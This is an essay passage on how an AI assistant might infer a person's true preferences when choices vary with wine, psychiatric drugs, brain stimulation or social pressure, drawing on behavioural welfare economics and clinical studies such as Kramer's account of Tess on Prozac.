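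Suppose Mara makes these choices, leaving slips aside:

| Options available | Without wine | After wine |
|---|---|---|
| Home, dinner, casino | Home | Dinner |
| Home, dinner | Home | Dinner |
| Home, casino | Home | Casino |
| Dinner, casino | Dinner | Dinner |

She never chooses the casino when dinner is available, so P* ranks dinner above the casino. Whether she chooses home over dinner, or home over the casino, depends on the condition, so P* ranks neither pair. An assistant that follows P* would steer her from the casino to dinner but would have no view on whether she should go out.

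The assistant can get a complete ranking by ignoring one of the conditions. If it ignores the choices made after wine, the order is home, dinner, casino. If it ignores the sober choices, the order is dinner, casino, home. Ignoring conditions can only make P* more informative, but the ranking depends on which ones the assistant ignores.

P* also does not allow for occasional slips. Even if Mara is a saver, she goes out on one in ten of her evenings without wine, and that is enough to stop P* from ranking home above dinner. Bernheim and Rangel prove that small anomalies have little effect on their criterion, but by "small" they mean that each choice is close to the best option, not that the person rarely picks the opposite one. The assistant would therefore have to count Mara's choices to work out what she chooses in each condition before it could apply P*.

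### Which conditions to remove

Bernheim and Rangel propose disregarding a choice when the person misunderstood the options through a failure of attention, memory, forecasting or learning. In one of their examples, someone chooses x after hearing both options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark on the second occasion, the choice of x is the better guide to what the person wants. In another example, American visitors to Britain look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and this is not evidence that they want to be hit by a car.

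Checking whether Mara's choices rest on false beliefs gives the assistant evidence besides the choices themselves, and it can count against either state. If she believes after wine that she has £400 left for the month when she has £90, her choices on those evenings rest on a false belief, and the assistant should disregard them. If she believes without wine that a £30 dinner would leave her unable to pay the rent, when she has six months' savings, her choices of quiet evenings are suspect instead. If she knows the facts in both states but cares about different things in each, this test rules out neither set of choices, and the conflict remains.

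Asking Mara which state to trust does not settle the question. Bernheim and Rangel explain why, using the example of a person who makes one choice in advance and the opposite choice when the moment comes. Any decision about which choice should count must itself be made in advance, so it cannot be neutral between them. Similarly, if the assistant asks Mara on a sober morning, it learns only what she thinks when sober.

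Bernheim and Rangel also consider following what a person ordinarily chooses and disregarding the exceptions, which is close to the majority rule. One of their objections is that a person may decide best under a rare condition, for instance if they understand the options only when they are presented in an unusual way. This is a good reason to allow a designated baseline, but it is also a reason not to choose one merely because it is normal.

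### Goldin and Reck's method

For some influences, no available state deserves full trust. A company can ask customers to opt in to data collection or to opt out of it, and neither arrangement is neutral. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work with both arrangements, which they call frames, instead of designating one as the baseline. Their method makes four assumptions:

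- The frame does not change what people prefer.
- Which frame a person faces has nothing to do with how they would choose, as when a company assigns frames at random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

Suppose 40 per cent of customers share their data when they have to opt in, and 65 per cent when they have to opt out. Those who opt in act against the default, so they would share either way. The 35 per cent who opt out would likewise refuse either way. So 75 per cent of customers are consistent, and 40/75 of those, or 53 per cent, prefer to share. The remaining 25 per cent follow the default, so their choices don't show which option they prefer. The proportion of all customers who prefer to share could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 65 per cent.

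Goldin and Reck applied this to a large American company that had switched its pension scheme from opt-in to automatic enrolment. Participation was 49.1 per cent before the change and 85.9 per cent after. By their method, 63.2 per cent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 per cent of those preferred to enrol. The figure for all employees depends on why the others followed the default. If the others had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same income, age, sex and race, 75 per cent of the workforce preferred to enrol. Under a model in which people follow the default when little is at stake for them, the figure was 69 per cent.

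The preferences of people unaffected by an influence can be a poor guide to the preferences of those it affects. In another of Goldin and Reck's invented examples, a change such as reducing time pressure makes customers less sensitive to the default, and the proportion who choose consistently rises from 75 to 95 per cent. Only a quarter of the newly consistent customers prefer to share their data, so support for sharing among all consistent customers falls from a 53 per cent majority to 47 per cent.

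One can treat each of Mara's evenings as a separate decision-maker and wine as a frame that pushes towards going out. In the log where she saves on 90 per cent of evenings without wine and 10 per cent of evenings with it, she would save either way on 10 per cent of evenings and go out either way on another 10 per cent. These consistent evenings split equally, and the share of all evenings on which she prefers saving could be anything from 10 to 90 per cent. The method gives no answer because it gives neither state more weight. The assumption about assignment is also doubtful, since Mara may open a bottle because she has already decided to go out.

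Using both frames does not protect against an influence that operates in both. Goldin and Reck give the example of employees who would refuse the pension under either default because they put too much weight on spending now. The method would record their refusal as a real preference. Similarly, if guilt kept Mara at home with or without wine, she would look like a consistent saver.

### The inner rational agent

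Many economists describe inferring a person's values as recovering what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain how the shell distorts choices, but economists assume the agent inside exists without explaining how it reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

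Infante and colleagues ask readers to imagine Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria when it is prominently displayed, and then SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. There is little reason to think the cake's position would no longer affect SuperReasoner. None of these advantages lets him work out how much he wants cake, so a person with perfect reasoning may still have preferences that change with the setting.

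They also cite an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The usual explanation, that losing something feels worse than failing to gain it, accounts for the gap but does not show which price is the mistake.

The objection is weaker where there is an independent standard for judging the choice. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who chooses a more expensive tariff for the same energy has probably made a mistake, since people generally prefer to pay less. Mara's case resembles the tariff example if wine makes her misread her bank balance, but it resembles the mug example if wine makes company more appealing to her and money less so.

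Bernheim and Rangel tried to avoid the problem by defining welfare through choices, without reference to underlying objectives. Infante and colleagues reply that discarding choices made when a person's reasoning was impaired still, in effect, purifies the data. Bernheim answered Sugden's later criticisms directly in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021), but his earlier work already contains a reply. In it, he agrees that "true preferences" are a fiction. People weigh up the many aspects of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the weights may depend on the context. He asks economists to defer to correctly informed choices and to accept that these may conflict. If someone would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how a trustworthy question is worded, then owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

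This reply answers the objection because it relies only on people's actual choices and what they knew when they made them. But it doesn't always give a single answer, which was the appeal of using a baseline. If Mara understands her options both with and without wine, Bernheim's approach lets us conclude only that her choices conflict.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification differently, by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how well the person reasons. This avoids assuming a hidden reasoner, but it gives Mara's assistant little help, since a saver and a spender can both have attitudes that fit together.

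The baseline rule does not require an inner agent, because Mara is actually in the baseline state on evenings without wine. But anyone who gives up the inner agent loses a ready-made argument for B3. If no truer self emerges when the wine wears off, the authority of her sober evenings needs another justification.

### Calm but uninformed

Calm is a common choice of baseline, and calm people probably make fewer slips, but they can still be badly informed. In an example of Bernheim's, Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas, which she likes best, so she picks it. She would have taken the apples if she had looked. Although her judgement about fruit is sound, her choice of box is a poor guide to what she wants. The same goes for Mara if she turns down a jazz club on a quiet evening without ever having heard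 live jazz.

Norma can solve her problem by looking in the box, but some knowledge is easier to get in particular states. Infante and colleagues describe a study in which office workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, whatever the time of delivery. If the snack will arrive late in the afternoon, a hungry worker is choosing in the state in which they will eat it, and may know better what will satisfy them than a worker choosing in the seemingly natural baseline state after lunch. Bernheim and Rangel similarly suggest, about decisions over time, that people may understand their needs best when those needs are immediate. Others would reply that a hungry person gives hunger too much weight, and the workers' choices are consistent with both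 views.

### Insights from unusual states

Suppose that after two glasses of wine Mara rings the sister she has not spoken to for three years, and realises how much she misses her. Under the baseline rule, the call does not count as evidence of what Mara values. If she still wants to make peace the next morning, her sober behaviour will soon show it, so the rule only briefly delays the right conclusion. An assistant can therefore treat what a person does in an unusual state as a suggestion of what they value, and check it against their baseline behaviour.

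Insights that fade are the hard case. By morning Mara may no longer want to speak to her sister, either because the wine had produced a passing sentiment or because her pride has returned and covered up a lasting one. Requiring every insight to last until morning lets the sober state overrule any of them, which is what B3 was supposed to justify.

Some experiences change what a person wants instead of revealing it. Strohmaier and Messerli ask how someone should choose a course of study that may change which career they prefer. The student's state before the course is free of its influence, so it could serve as a baseline. But an assistant that used this baseline would treat every ambition the student acquired during the course as a distortion. Most people would reject that conclusion, even though they would accept it for desires caused by drinking a bottle of wine. Being free of an influence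 therefore cannot be enough to make a state the standard for what a person values.

Even when the baseline has authority, the values a person holds in it may include being free to act on desires that arise in other states. Sugden describes going into a shop on a hot day and buying a chilled sweet drink, although he normally dislikes sweet drinks. He supposes that he would not have bought it if it had been on a lower shelf. His desire for the drink was unstable, but on reflection he still values being free to satisfy such desires. Similarly, Mara might say on a sober morning that she wants to save money, and also that she wants nobody to interfere when she changes her mind over a glass of wine on an evening out. An assistant that inferred only the first wish and blocked her card after the second glass would act against her baseline values.

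## Long-term medication

Mara's log includes evenings with and without wine, but someone who takes a drug every day may have no recent drug-free evenings. The majority rule then selects whatever the person values on the drug. A drug-free baseline selects what they valued years ago, or what they value on the odd day they miss a dose or when they are ill.

In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer describes a patient for whom the two rules give opposite answers. Tess, an executive in her early thirties, had raised her nine younger siblings and gone from one abusive affair to another. When she became depressed, Kramer prescribed imipramine, an older antidepressant, and a month later she told him, "I am myself again." Kramer was less satisfied, partly because she still sobbed whenever he mentioned the man who had left her. When Prozac came on the market, he prescribed that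 instead, hoping to restore Tess rather than change her.

Two weeks later she no longer felt weary, and she was soon going on three dates a weekend. She became firmer with the unions she negotiated with, lost some old friends, and moved farther from her mother than she had ever lived before. After about nine months she stopped taking the drug and continued to do well. Eight months after that, during new union talks, she asked Kramer for Prozac again.

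| Period | Drug | How Tess described herself |
|---|---|---|
| Adult life before treatment | None | Depressed all along, as she later saw it |
| After a month of treatment | Imipramine | "Myself again" |
| About nine months | Prozac | Clearheaded, after years that now seemed like a drugged state |
| First months after stopping | None | Less sharp and energetic, but no longer driven by guilt |
| Eight months after stopping | None | "Not myself" |

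Kramer wrote the prescription, though he wondered who his patient had been all those years, if not herself. He also noticed that she may have felt exactly the same on imipramine as she did eight months after stopping Prozac, although she recognised herself in only one of these states.

### What each rule concludes about Tess

Suppose an assistant has a record of Tess's life from the age of 18, and she first takes Prozac at 32. When she stops, she has been on the drug for about 5 per cent of the record, so an assistant using the majority rule would take the values of the cautious, dutiful Tess as her sober values. If she goes back on Prozac eight months later and stays on it, the medicated episodes become the majority when she is about 47, and the assistant would switch to her medicated values. But if the record begins with her first prescription, the assistant would choose her medicated values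 from the start, and eight months off the drug are too short to reverse that.

The majority rule's second premise (M2) is that influenced episodes are a minority. If Prozac is the influence, M2 is false for anyone who takes the drug for most of their life. The shorter record also violates M3, because it leaves out 14 years. But Tess came to think that depression was the influence and that Prozac had freed her from it. On that view, her medicated episodes are the sober ones, and M2 is false for the long record instead.

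The baseline rule has different problems. B1 holds because a pharmacy record or a blood test can identify drug-free periods. B2 is doubtful because a period free of Prozac may not be free of depression. B4 fails if Tess rarely stops taking the drug. B5 fails because "off Prozac" covers three different states in the table. The assistant could use her life before treatment as the baseline, but it would then be planning for her at 47 based on what she wanted at 31.

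Tess is only one patient, described by her own doctor, Kramer, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books dismissed his theory of the self as fanciful. Controlled studies give better evidence of whether common drugs change what people want or only relieve their symptoms.

### Antidepressants and personality

Tony Tang and colleagues tested this in *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009). They randomly assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to paroxetine (120 people), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy (60). Paroxetine is in the same class of drugs as Prozac. Before and after treatment, the patients answered questionnaires about extraversion and neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious, guilty and easily upset.

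Depressed people may describe themselves as more neurotic than they are, so a drug could seem to change their personality just by relieving the depression. The placebo group provided a test of this. Their depression fell by 1.2 standard deviations, but their neuroticism fell by only 0.18 and their extraversion hardly changed. Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion, as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally. *SSRIs Produce Positive Changes in Two Personality Traits*, in Psychiatric News, reports that the placebo relieved depression 75 per cent as well as the drug did over the eight weeks.

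*Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* also found that paroxetine reduced neuroticism more than a placebo after allowing for changes in psychological symptoms. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* found that escitalopram, a related drug, had no major direct effect on neuroticism in healthy relatives of depressed patients. However, none of them had high neuroticism to begin with, so the drug had less room to reduce it. In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, depressed patients became less neurotic and less impulsive over six weeks on escitalopram, but the trial compared it with psilocybin therapy rather than a placebo, so the drug's own effect is hard to separate from recovery. These drugs probably change the personality of some depressed people, but the evidence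 that they do so in healthy people is weak.

In Tang and colleagues' trial, cognitive therapy also changed personality more than the placebo did, although its advantage on neuroticism was no longer significant after they controlled for improvement in depression. Few people would want an assistant to discard everything a patient chose after successful therapy. A change in personality is therefore not enough to show that a treatment has distorted someone's values.

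### The price of a shock

Personality questionnaires do not measure values directly, since a calmer person might want the same things with less fear. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) measured choices instead. In one study, 89 healthy volunteers took a placebo or a single dose of citalopram, another antidepressant in the same class as Prozac. In a second, 86 took a placebo or levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine and which doctors use to treat Parkinson's disease. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken what.

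Each volunteer then made 172 choices between money for themselves and mildly painful electric shocks, which went either to them or to an anonymous stranger. A computer picked one choice at the end and carried it out. Crockett and colleagues fitted a model to the choices which, leaving out a term for loss aversion, is

ΔV = (1 − κ) · Δm − κ · Δs

Here ΔV is the value of switching from the default option to the alternative, Δm is the extra money, and Δs is the number of extra shocks. The parameter κ measures harm aversion and ranges from 0 to 1. A person with κ at 0 will accept any number of shocks for more money, while a person with κ near 1 will give up a lot of money to avoid one shock. The model estimates κ separately for shocks to oneself and shocks to the stranger.

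| | Price per shock to oneself | Price per shock to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p |
| Citalopram | 60p | 73p |

Suppose an assistant has to decide on behalf of one of these volunteers whether to accept 50p for each extra shock to a stranger. It would accept if it had learned from choices that matched the average price on placebo, but refuse if those choices matched the average price on citalopram.

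Levodopa had a weaker effect. People on the placebo demanded more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. Levodopa removed most of that difference, so volunteers who took it gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment. Neither drug changed how much pain people could bear, and changes in mood did not explain the results. A person's values might therefore shift without any feeling to alert them.

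Each volunteer in the experiment took a single dose of either a drug or a placebo. The results show that these drugs can change choices within hours, but the experiment did not test whether years of daily use have the same effect.

### Gambling on dopamine agonists

The clearest evidence on daily use comes from dopamine agonists, which treat Parkinson's disease by stimulating the brain's dopamine receptors. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues studied 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they selected patients at random during scheduled clinic visits and interviewed them about gambling, sexual behaviour, buying and binge eating. HealthDay's *Impulse Control Disorders Common in Parkinson's Disease* reports that 17.1 per cent of patients taking an agonist had at least one impulse control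 disorder, compared with 6.9 per cent of those not taking one. A manufacturer of such drugs partly funded the study.

A single survey cannot establish that the drugs caused the difference, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. Younger patients, smokers and people with a family history of gambling problems were also more likely to have a disorder. Nearly everyone in the comparison group, who did not take an agonist, must have taken levodopa, because about 98 per cent of all patients took one or both.

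A French study that followed 411 patients for an average of 3.3 years gives stronger evidence of cause. Of the 260 patients who took an agonist and had no such disorder at the start, 52 per cent developed one, according to NEJM Journal Watch. MDedge reports that the disorders became more common with higher doses and longer use, and gradually faded after patients stopped taking the drug. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) cites an analysis of data collected between 1968 and 2020 that also found a high incidence among patients on these drugs.

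Suppose a man who never gambled starts taking an agonist and then spends most evenings betting. Under the majority rule, betting soon counts as one of his sober values, whereas a baseline from before the prescription would still favour thrift. Most people would side with the baseline. In Tess's case many would side with the medicated values, although both cases give the rules the same facts to work with, namely a daily drug and a new pattern of behaviour that replaced an older one. Neither rule can match common judgement in both cases unless someone first decides which drug distorts a person's values and which one heals.

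### A choice made with the stimulator off

Doctors can switch off a brain stimulator much faster than a patient can come off most drugs, so it is easier to consult the person in both states. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a Dutch patient who had electrodes implanted in his brain to treat advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after the operation, at the age of 62, he became manic. He behaved chaotically, had an inflated idea of his own importance and ran up serious debts. Adjusting the stimulator restored his judgement but left him bedridden, and no setting let him both move and think clearly.

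The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, lucid but immobile, or on a psychiatric ward with stimulation that let him move but made him manic. His doctors judged him competent to decide while the stimulation was off, and in that state he chose the ward. They had him legally committed, as he wished.

He would spend nearly all his time under stimulation, so under the majority rule his manic values, including those behind his debts, would eventually count as his own. M2 would then be false. The baseline rule does better because, in the unstimulated state, he wanted the stimulator on without necessarily approving of everything he would do once it was. Glannon's *Stimulating brains, altering minds* describes the mania as a side effect that the patient accepted for the sake of movement. An assistant could therefore support his decision and still refuse to treat his spending sprees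 as evidence of what he valued.

B2 is still open to question. Without stimulation the man was free of mania but unable to leave his bed, and his distress could have affected his choice. Glannon replies that the man showed no obvious emotional impairment, and that neither mild depression nor desperation would have made him incompetent. This is a good defence of his right to decide but a less convincing defence of B2, because a competent person can still give too much weight to their current suffering, as the hungry office workers may have done when they ordered snacks. B4 also fails, because a bedridden man makes few of the everyday choices about money that an assistant would need to observe.

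The choice also took away his ability to reconsider it. Glannon compares it to an advance directive, in which a person decides about their care before dementia takes away their judgement, but notes that doctors can restore this patient's judgement by switching off the stimulator. He argues that they should later offer to switch it off so that the man could reconsider, unless the man competently refused that too. An assistant could observe the man's baseline state again during each such pause.

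Another patient might have chosen differently. Glannon mentions Freud, who had a painful cancer for years but refused anything stronger than aspirin until near the end because he wanted to think clearly. The Dutch case is also unusual. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* cites an estimate that about 4 per cent of patients with this kind of stimulation develop hypomania, a milder form of mania. Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020) report in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* that impulse-control disorders become less common in most studies that compare patients before and after the operation, though patients often take less dopamine medication afterwards.

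### Does treatment reveal the self or replace it?

Tess thought that Prozac had revealed who she really was. This is somewhat plausible, because much of what she cared about survived the treatment. She kept up her voluntary work in the housing projects where she had grown up, and she gave her mother a birthday party at which they could at last acknowledge how hard the past had been. But feeling more like oneself is weak evidence, because Mara could feel the same way after her second glass of wine. Kramer points out that people also take street drugs to "feel normal", and that cocaine makes insecure people feel confident.

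Others fear that a drug replaces the self. The bioethicist Carl Elliott worries that even a better personality may not be one's own. Kramer shared some of this unease and wondered whether Prozac had removed quirks that gave Tess her character. The writer Lauren Slater found that her drive to write diminished on Prozac, and she worried about losing touch with her "essential self", according to Media Awareness Project's *Helping A Dissonant Psyche Sing*.

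The problem with this view is that it treats the earlier personality as authentic merely because it came first. Poverty, abuse and her mother's depression had shaped Tess's caution, and she had chosen none of them. Kramer also suspected that his unease partly reflected a preference for melancholy people over cheerful ones. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, observe that nearly everyone has to revise their sense of who they are at some point, such as after a divorce or the death of a partner.

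They conclude that what matters is whether patients experience the change as disruptive or liberating. The philosopher David DeGrazia had earlier made a similar argument about Prozac, that people can use a drug to shape themselves authentically if the project is their own. By this standard, Tess's case differs from the gambler's if she welcomes her change and he regrets his.

However, what people endorse can depend on their current state and past experience. Tess accepted her subdued self on imipramine, but after taking Prozac she rejected what may have been the same self. She may have learned that life could be better, or the drug may have changed her standard for judging it. Kramer did not always defer to his patients. The Los Angeles Times' *Making Peace With Prozac* (1993) reports that he refused to put an architect called Sam back on Prozac, although Sam preferred the self he had discovered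 on it, and that Sam got the drug from another doctor.

Philosophers disagree about the Dutch patient along similar lines. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, contrasts Glannon, who discusses the patient's case in terms of autonomy, with Felicitas Kraemer, who thinks authenticity mattered more in the decision she examines. Richter objects that Kraemer's conclusions rest on the testimony of one patient.

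For the baseline rule, this dispute concerns B3, the premise that the baseline has authority. Someone who thinks Prozac revealed Tess's true self will choose the medicated state as her baseline, and someone who thinks it replaced her true self will choose the state before treatment. If Tess's own endorsement determines the baseline, the assistant must still decide when to ask her.

### Stopping a drug

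Observing Tess after she stops taking Prozac might not help an assistant avoid these problems. In the first months after stopping, she was neither as carefree as she had been on the drug nor as burdened as she had been before it. Either some effect of Prozac had outlasted the treatment, or she had kept what she learned while taking it.

Stopping can also have effects of its own. Kramer tells Aftab in the interview *30 Years of Listening to Prozac* that doctors often reduce doses too fast, that stopping abruptly can be intolerable, and that doctors may mistake withdrawal for a return of the illness. Suppose Tess is tearful and cautious a month after her last pill. She could be in withdrawal, which will pass, or depressed again, or back to her ordinary temperament. Only her ordinary temperament would be the baseline the assistant wants, but she might behave much the same in all three cases.

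Even a short withdrawal could spoil the estimate. The weak saver, who saves on 62 per cent of sober evenings, needed about 45 baseline choices. If she stops a daily drug to provide them, and withdrawal makes her spend on nine of those evenings, she would be expected to save on only about half of the 45. The assistant could discard the first few weeks, but it would need to know how long withdrawal lasts for her. For someone on opioid maintenance, who takes a prescribed opioid in place of a street drug, most of the first drug-free days would be days of withdrawal.

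Similar problems arise with brain stimulation. Glannon mentions reports of rebound depression when doctors switched a stimulator off. Pugh's *No going back?* (2019) discusses the opposite problem, in which benefits continue after stimulation stops. Researchers found this in patients who had received stimulation for movement disorders for more than four and a half years, and suggested that the brain may have reorganised. An earlier study of patients treated for six months found no similar effect.

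Pugh distinguishes changes that are only temporary from changes that somebody can control. A cold, for example, is temporary, but nobody can decide when it ends. The assistant needs the change to be controllable as well as temporary, because it has to know when the influence has gone. The gambling that dopamine agonists cause seems to be temporary but not fully controllable, since it fades gradually after the patient stops taking them. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study* found that most impulsive behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking agonists than among those still taking them. That fits a gradual recovery, although the survey compared different people rather than following the same people over time.

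Tapering off a drug reduces the risk of withdrawal, and Kramer says most of his patients who forgot to renew their prescriptions continued to do well. Tapering can take months, though, and in that time Tess might change jobs or fall in love, which would put B5 in doubt for reasons unrelated to the drug. Coming off the drug could also bring back her depression. An assistant should not encourage her to take that risk just so it can observe what she wants without Prozac.

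## Habitual company and social pressure

An assistant can look up when Tess took Prozac, but nobody records when other people influence her, and that influence can continue after they leave. Suppose Mara's office holds a karaoke night every Friday and she always goes. To apply the baseline rule, the assistant needs to observe her free of her colleagues' influence, and the obvious choice is to observe her when she is alone.

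In 2025, Americans aged 15 and over were awake for about 15 hours on an average day, and spent 6.8 of those hours alone and 7.3 with others (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Waking hours spent alone or with others, by selected characteristics*). Ninety-four per cent spent at least some waking time alone (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Waking hours spent alone or with others, by sex and household composition*). But the survey behind these figures counts people as alone whenever nobody else is physically present, even if they are on a video call (Our World in Data, 2025). Other people may also influence choices made when someone really is alone, such as which present to buy or which shirt to wear to work. Since people already spend almost half of their waking time in company, another quarter of an hour a day of such choices would mean that others influence more than half of it. If all of that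 influence counts as distortion, M2, the premise that influenced episodes are a minority, is false for the average American.

Solitude also offers a different set of choices. When Mara spends an evening alone, she decides whether to read or watch television, but not whether to sing in front of her colleagues. As a baseline, solitude is therefore more unrepresentative than rare, because it leaves out many of the choices the assistant needs to learn about.

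### Public and private preferences

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains how social pressure can hide what people want. A person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference is the one they convey to others. Preference falsification means conveying a public preference that differs from the private one. In Kuran's model, a person chooses the public preference y that maximises

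V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

x is the private preference. Both x and y run from 0, for the existing arrangement, to 1, for the alternative. R is the value of the reputation that y brings, which grows with the share of people publicly on the same side. N is the value of integrity, which falls as y moves away from x. The formula leaves out the benefit of getting the preferred outcome, because one person's stance hardly affects the outcome. This omission is reasonable for a country or a large office, but less so for four friends, where one objection might change the plan.

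Suppose everyone in Mara's office privately prefers to drop karaoke, with x at 0.8. Let reputation be worth twice the share of colleagues on the same side, ignoring a constant equal for both sides. Let integrity be worth 1 minus the distance between x and y.

| Share expected to object | Value of going along | Value of objecting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| 40% | 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |

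If everyone expects no objections, everyone goes, and karaoke continues indefinitely even though nobody wants it. If everyone expects 40 per cent to object, everyone objects. An assistant using the majority rule would infer opposite values in the two cases, although the private preferences are identical.

Kuran developed the model to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability, and the Shah fell 16 months later. Kuran argues that a regime most people privately hate can seem secure while each person waits for others to speak up, until a small shock makes enough people speak up that the rest follow. The theory fits such cases well but is hard to test on them, because nobody measured private preferences beforehand and people have reason to claim afterwards that they always opposed the old regime.

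The same problem affects any attempt to infer what people want from what they do. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, gives the example of someone who joins a riot against the government. Joining shows that the person would rather riot than not, but they may have joined only because they thought it dangerous to stay out.

### What students and husbands thought of one another

The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton University students how comfortable they were with campus drinking, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. As Schroeder and Prentice (1998) recount in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, students from all four years rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. Psychologists call this kind of shared misperception pluralistic ignorance.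 Over time, the men's private attitudes moved towards the norm they had misperceived, while the women's did not.

Students who overestimate how comfortable their peers are with drinking may still be fairly comfortable with it themselves. On a scale from 1 to 11, the new students in Schroeder and Prentice's study rated their own comfort at 7.0 on average and the average student's at 7.8. Knowing about the misperception would justify only a small correction to an estimate of what these students valued.

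Schroeder and Prentice also tested whether exposing the misperception changes how much students drink. New students attended a 20-minute discussion, either about the misperception or about making responsible decisions. Of the 452 who took part, 143 answered questions four to six months later. Those who had discussed the misperception reported 3.1 drinks a week, and the others reported 5.1. The difference was only just statistically significant and relies on students' own reports. The two groups' estimates of the average student's comfort with drinking did not differ detectably, so the discussion probably worked by weakening the pressure to conform.

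Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied men's views on women working in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives work. They surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, anonymously on their phones, in groups of about 30 from the same area. Eighty-seven per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. When asked how many others in their group agreed, the men guessed 63 per cent on average, and 72 per cent of them guessed too low.

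Half of the men, chosen at random, then saw the true figure for their group. Finally, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs.

| Outcome | Not told | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up | 23% | 32% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7% | 9% |

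The last three rows come from phone calls three to five months later, which reached about three quarters of the men. The difference in employment was too small to distinguish from chance.

The men might have claimed to support women's work because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 men across the country. Some received a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with. Only some of the lists included the statement about women's work, so the researchers could estimate support for it without learning any individual's view. The estimate was 80 per cent, close to the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women's work, but found markedly different patterns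 on questions about how that work affects the family. These men's support for allowing women to work therefore does not fully show what they want for their own households.

The experiment is good evidence that a mistaken belief about the neighbours had held some men back. It doesn't show that the men who learned the true figure acted without social influence, because being told that 87 per cent of your neighbours approve is also social pressure. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask for the men's own opinions again, so they cannot rule out that the figure changed some minds. But the effect was the same size among men who had already said they supported women's work, which suggests that most of the men acted on a view they already held.

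### Drinking in company

Experiments on alcohol can test whether company changes what people want as well as what they admit to wanting. In *Attempts to Influence the Value of Alcohol by Manipulating Social Influence*, Yates, Rose and Jones (2023) asked 157 regular drinkers to imagine an evening in a pub and say how many drinks they would have if drinks were free.

| Imagined company | Average number of drinks |
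|---|---|
| Friends who are drinking | 6.6 |
| Nobody | 4.2 |
| Friends who are drinking, while cutting down for health reasons | 2.8 |
| Friends who are not drinking | 2.7 |

The answers for drinking alone fall between those for the two kinds of company, so if solitude is the baseline, drinking friends raise the value of alcohol and abstaining friends lower it. But the experiment doesn't show that solitude is neutral, and being alone in a pub for four hours is itself unusual. The participants also all imagined the scenes in the same order, so earlier answers may have affected later ones. In a second experiment, 241 people saw pictures of drinkers enjoying themselves or not, in a bar or at home. The pictures had no significant effect on how often people then chose images of alcohol over images of food.

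In a later study, *Social influence increases the value and consumption of alcohol in the laboratory*, Yates, Miller and colleagues (2025) measured actual drinking. They paired each of 140 regular drinkers with a confederate, who worked for the researchers but posed as another participant. Both were given half a pint of beer or cider for five minutes, though the confederate's was alcohol-free. The confederate either said they really liked the drink and finished most of it, or said they really disliked it and left most of it. The researchers then put a divider between the two and gave the participant a pint to drink as they wished for ten minutes. Participants drank an average of 221 millilitres after praise and 165 after criticism. Whether the room looked like a pub or a plain laboratory made no significant difference.

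The evidence that the drink had become more valuable to people is weaker. Only one of five measures of value differed significantly between praise and criticism. If drinks were free, participants would have had 4.3 after praise and 3.4 after criticism. If company had no effect and the measures were independent, there would be a 23 per cent chance of at least one significant result. There was also no neutral condition, so praise may have increased drinking, or criticism may have reduced it.

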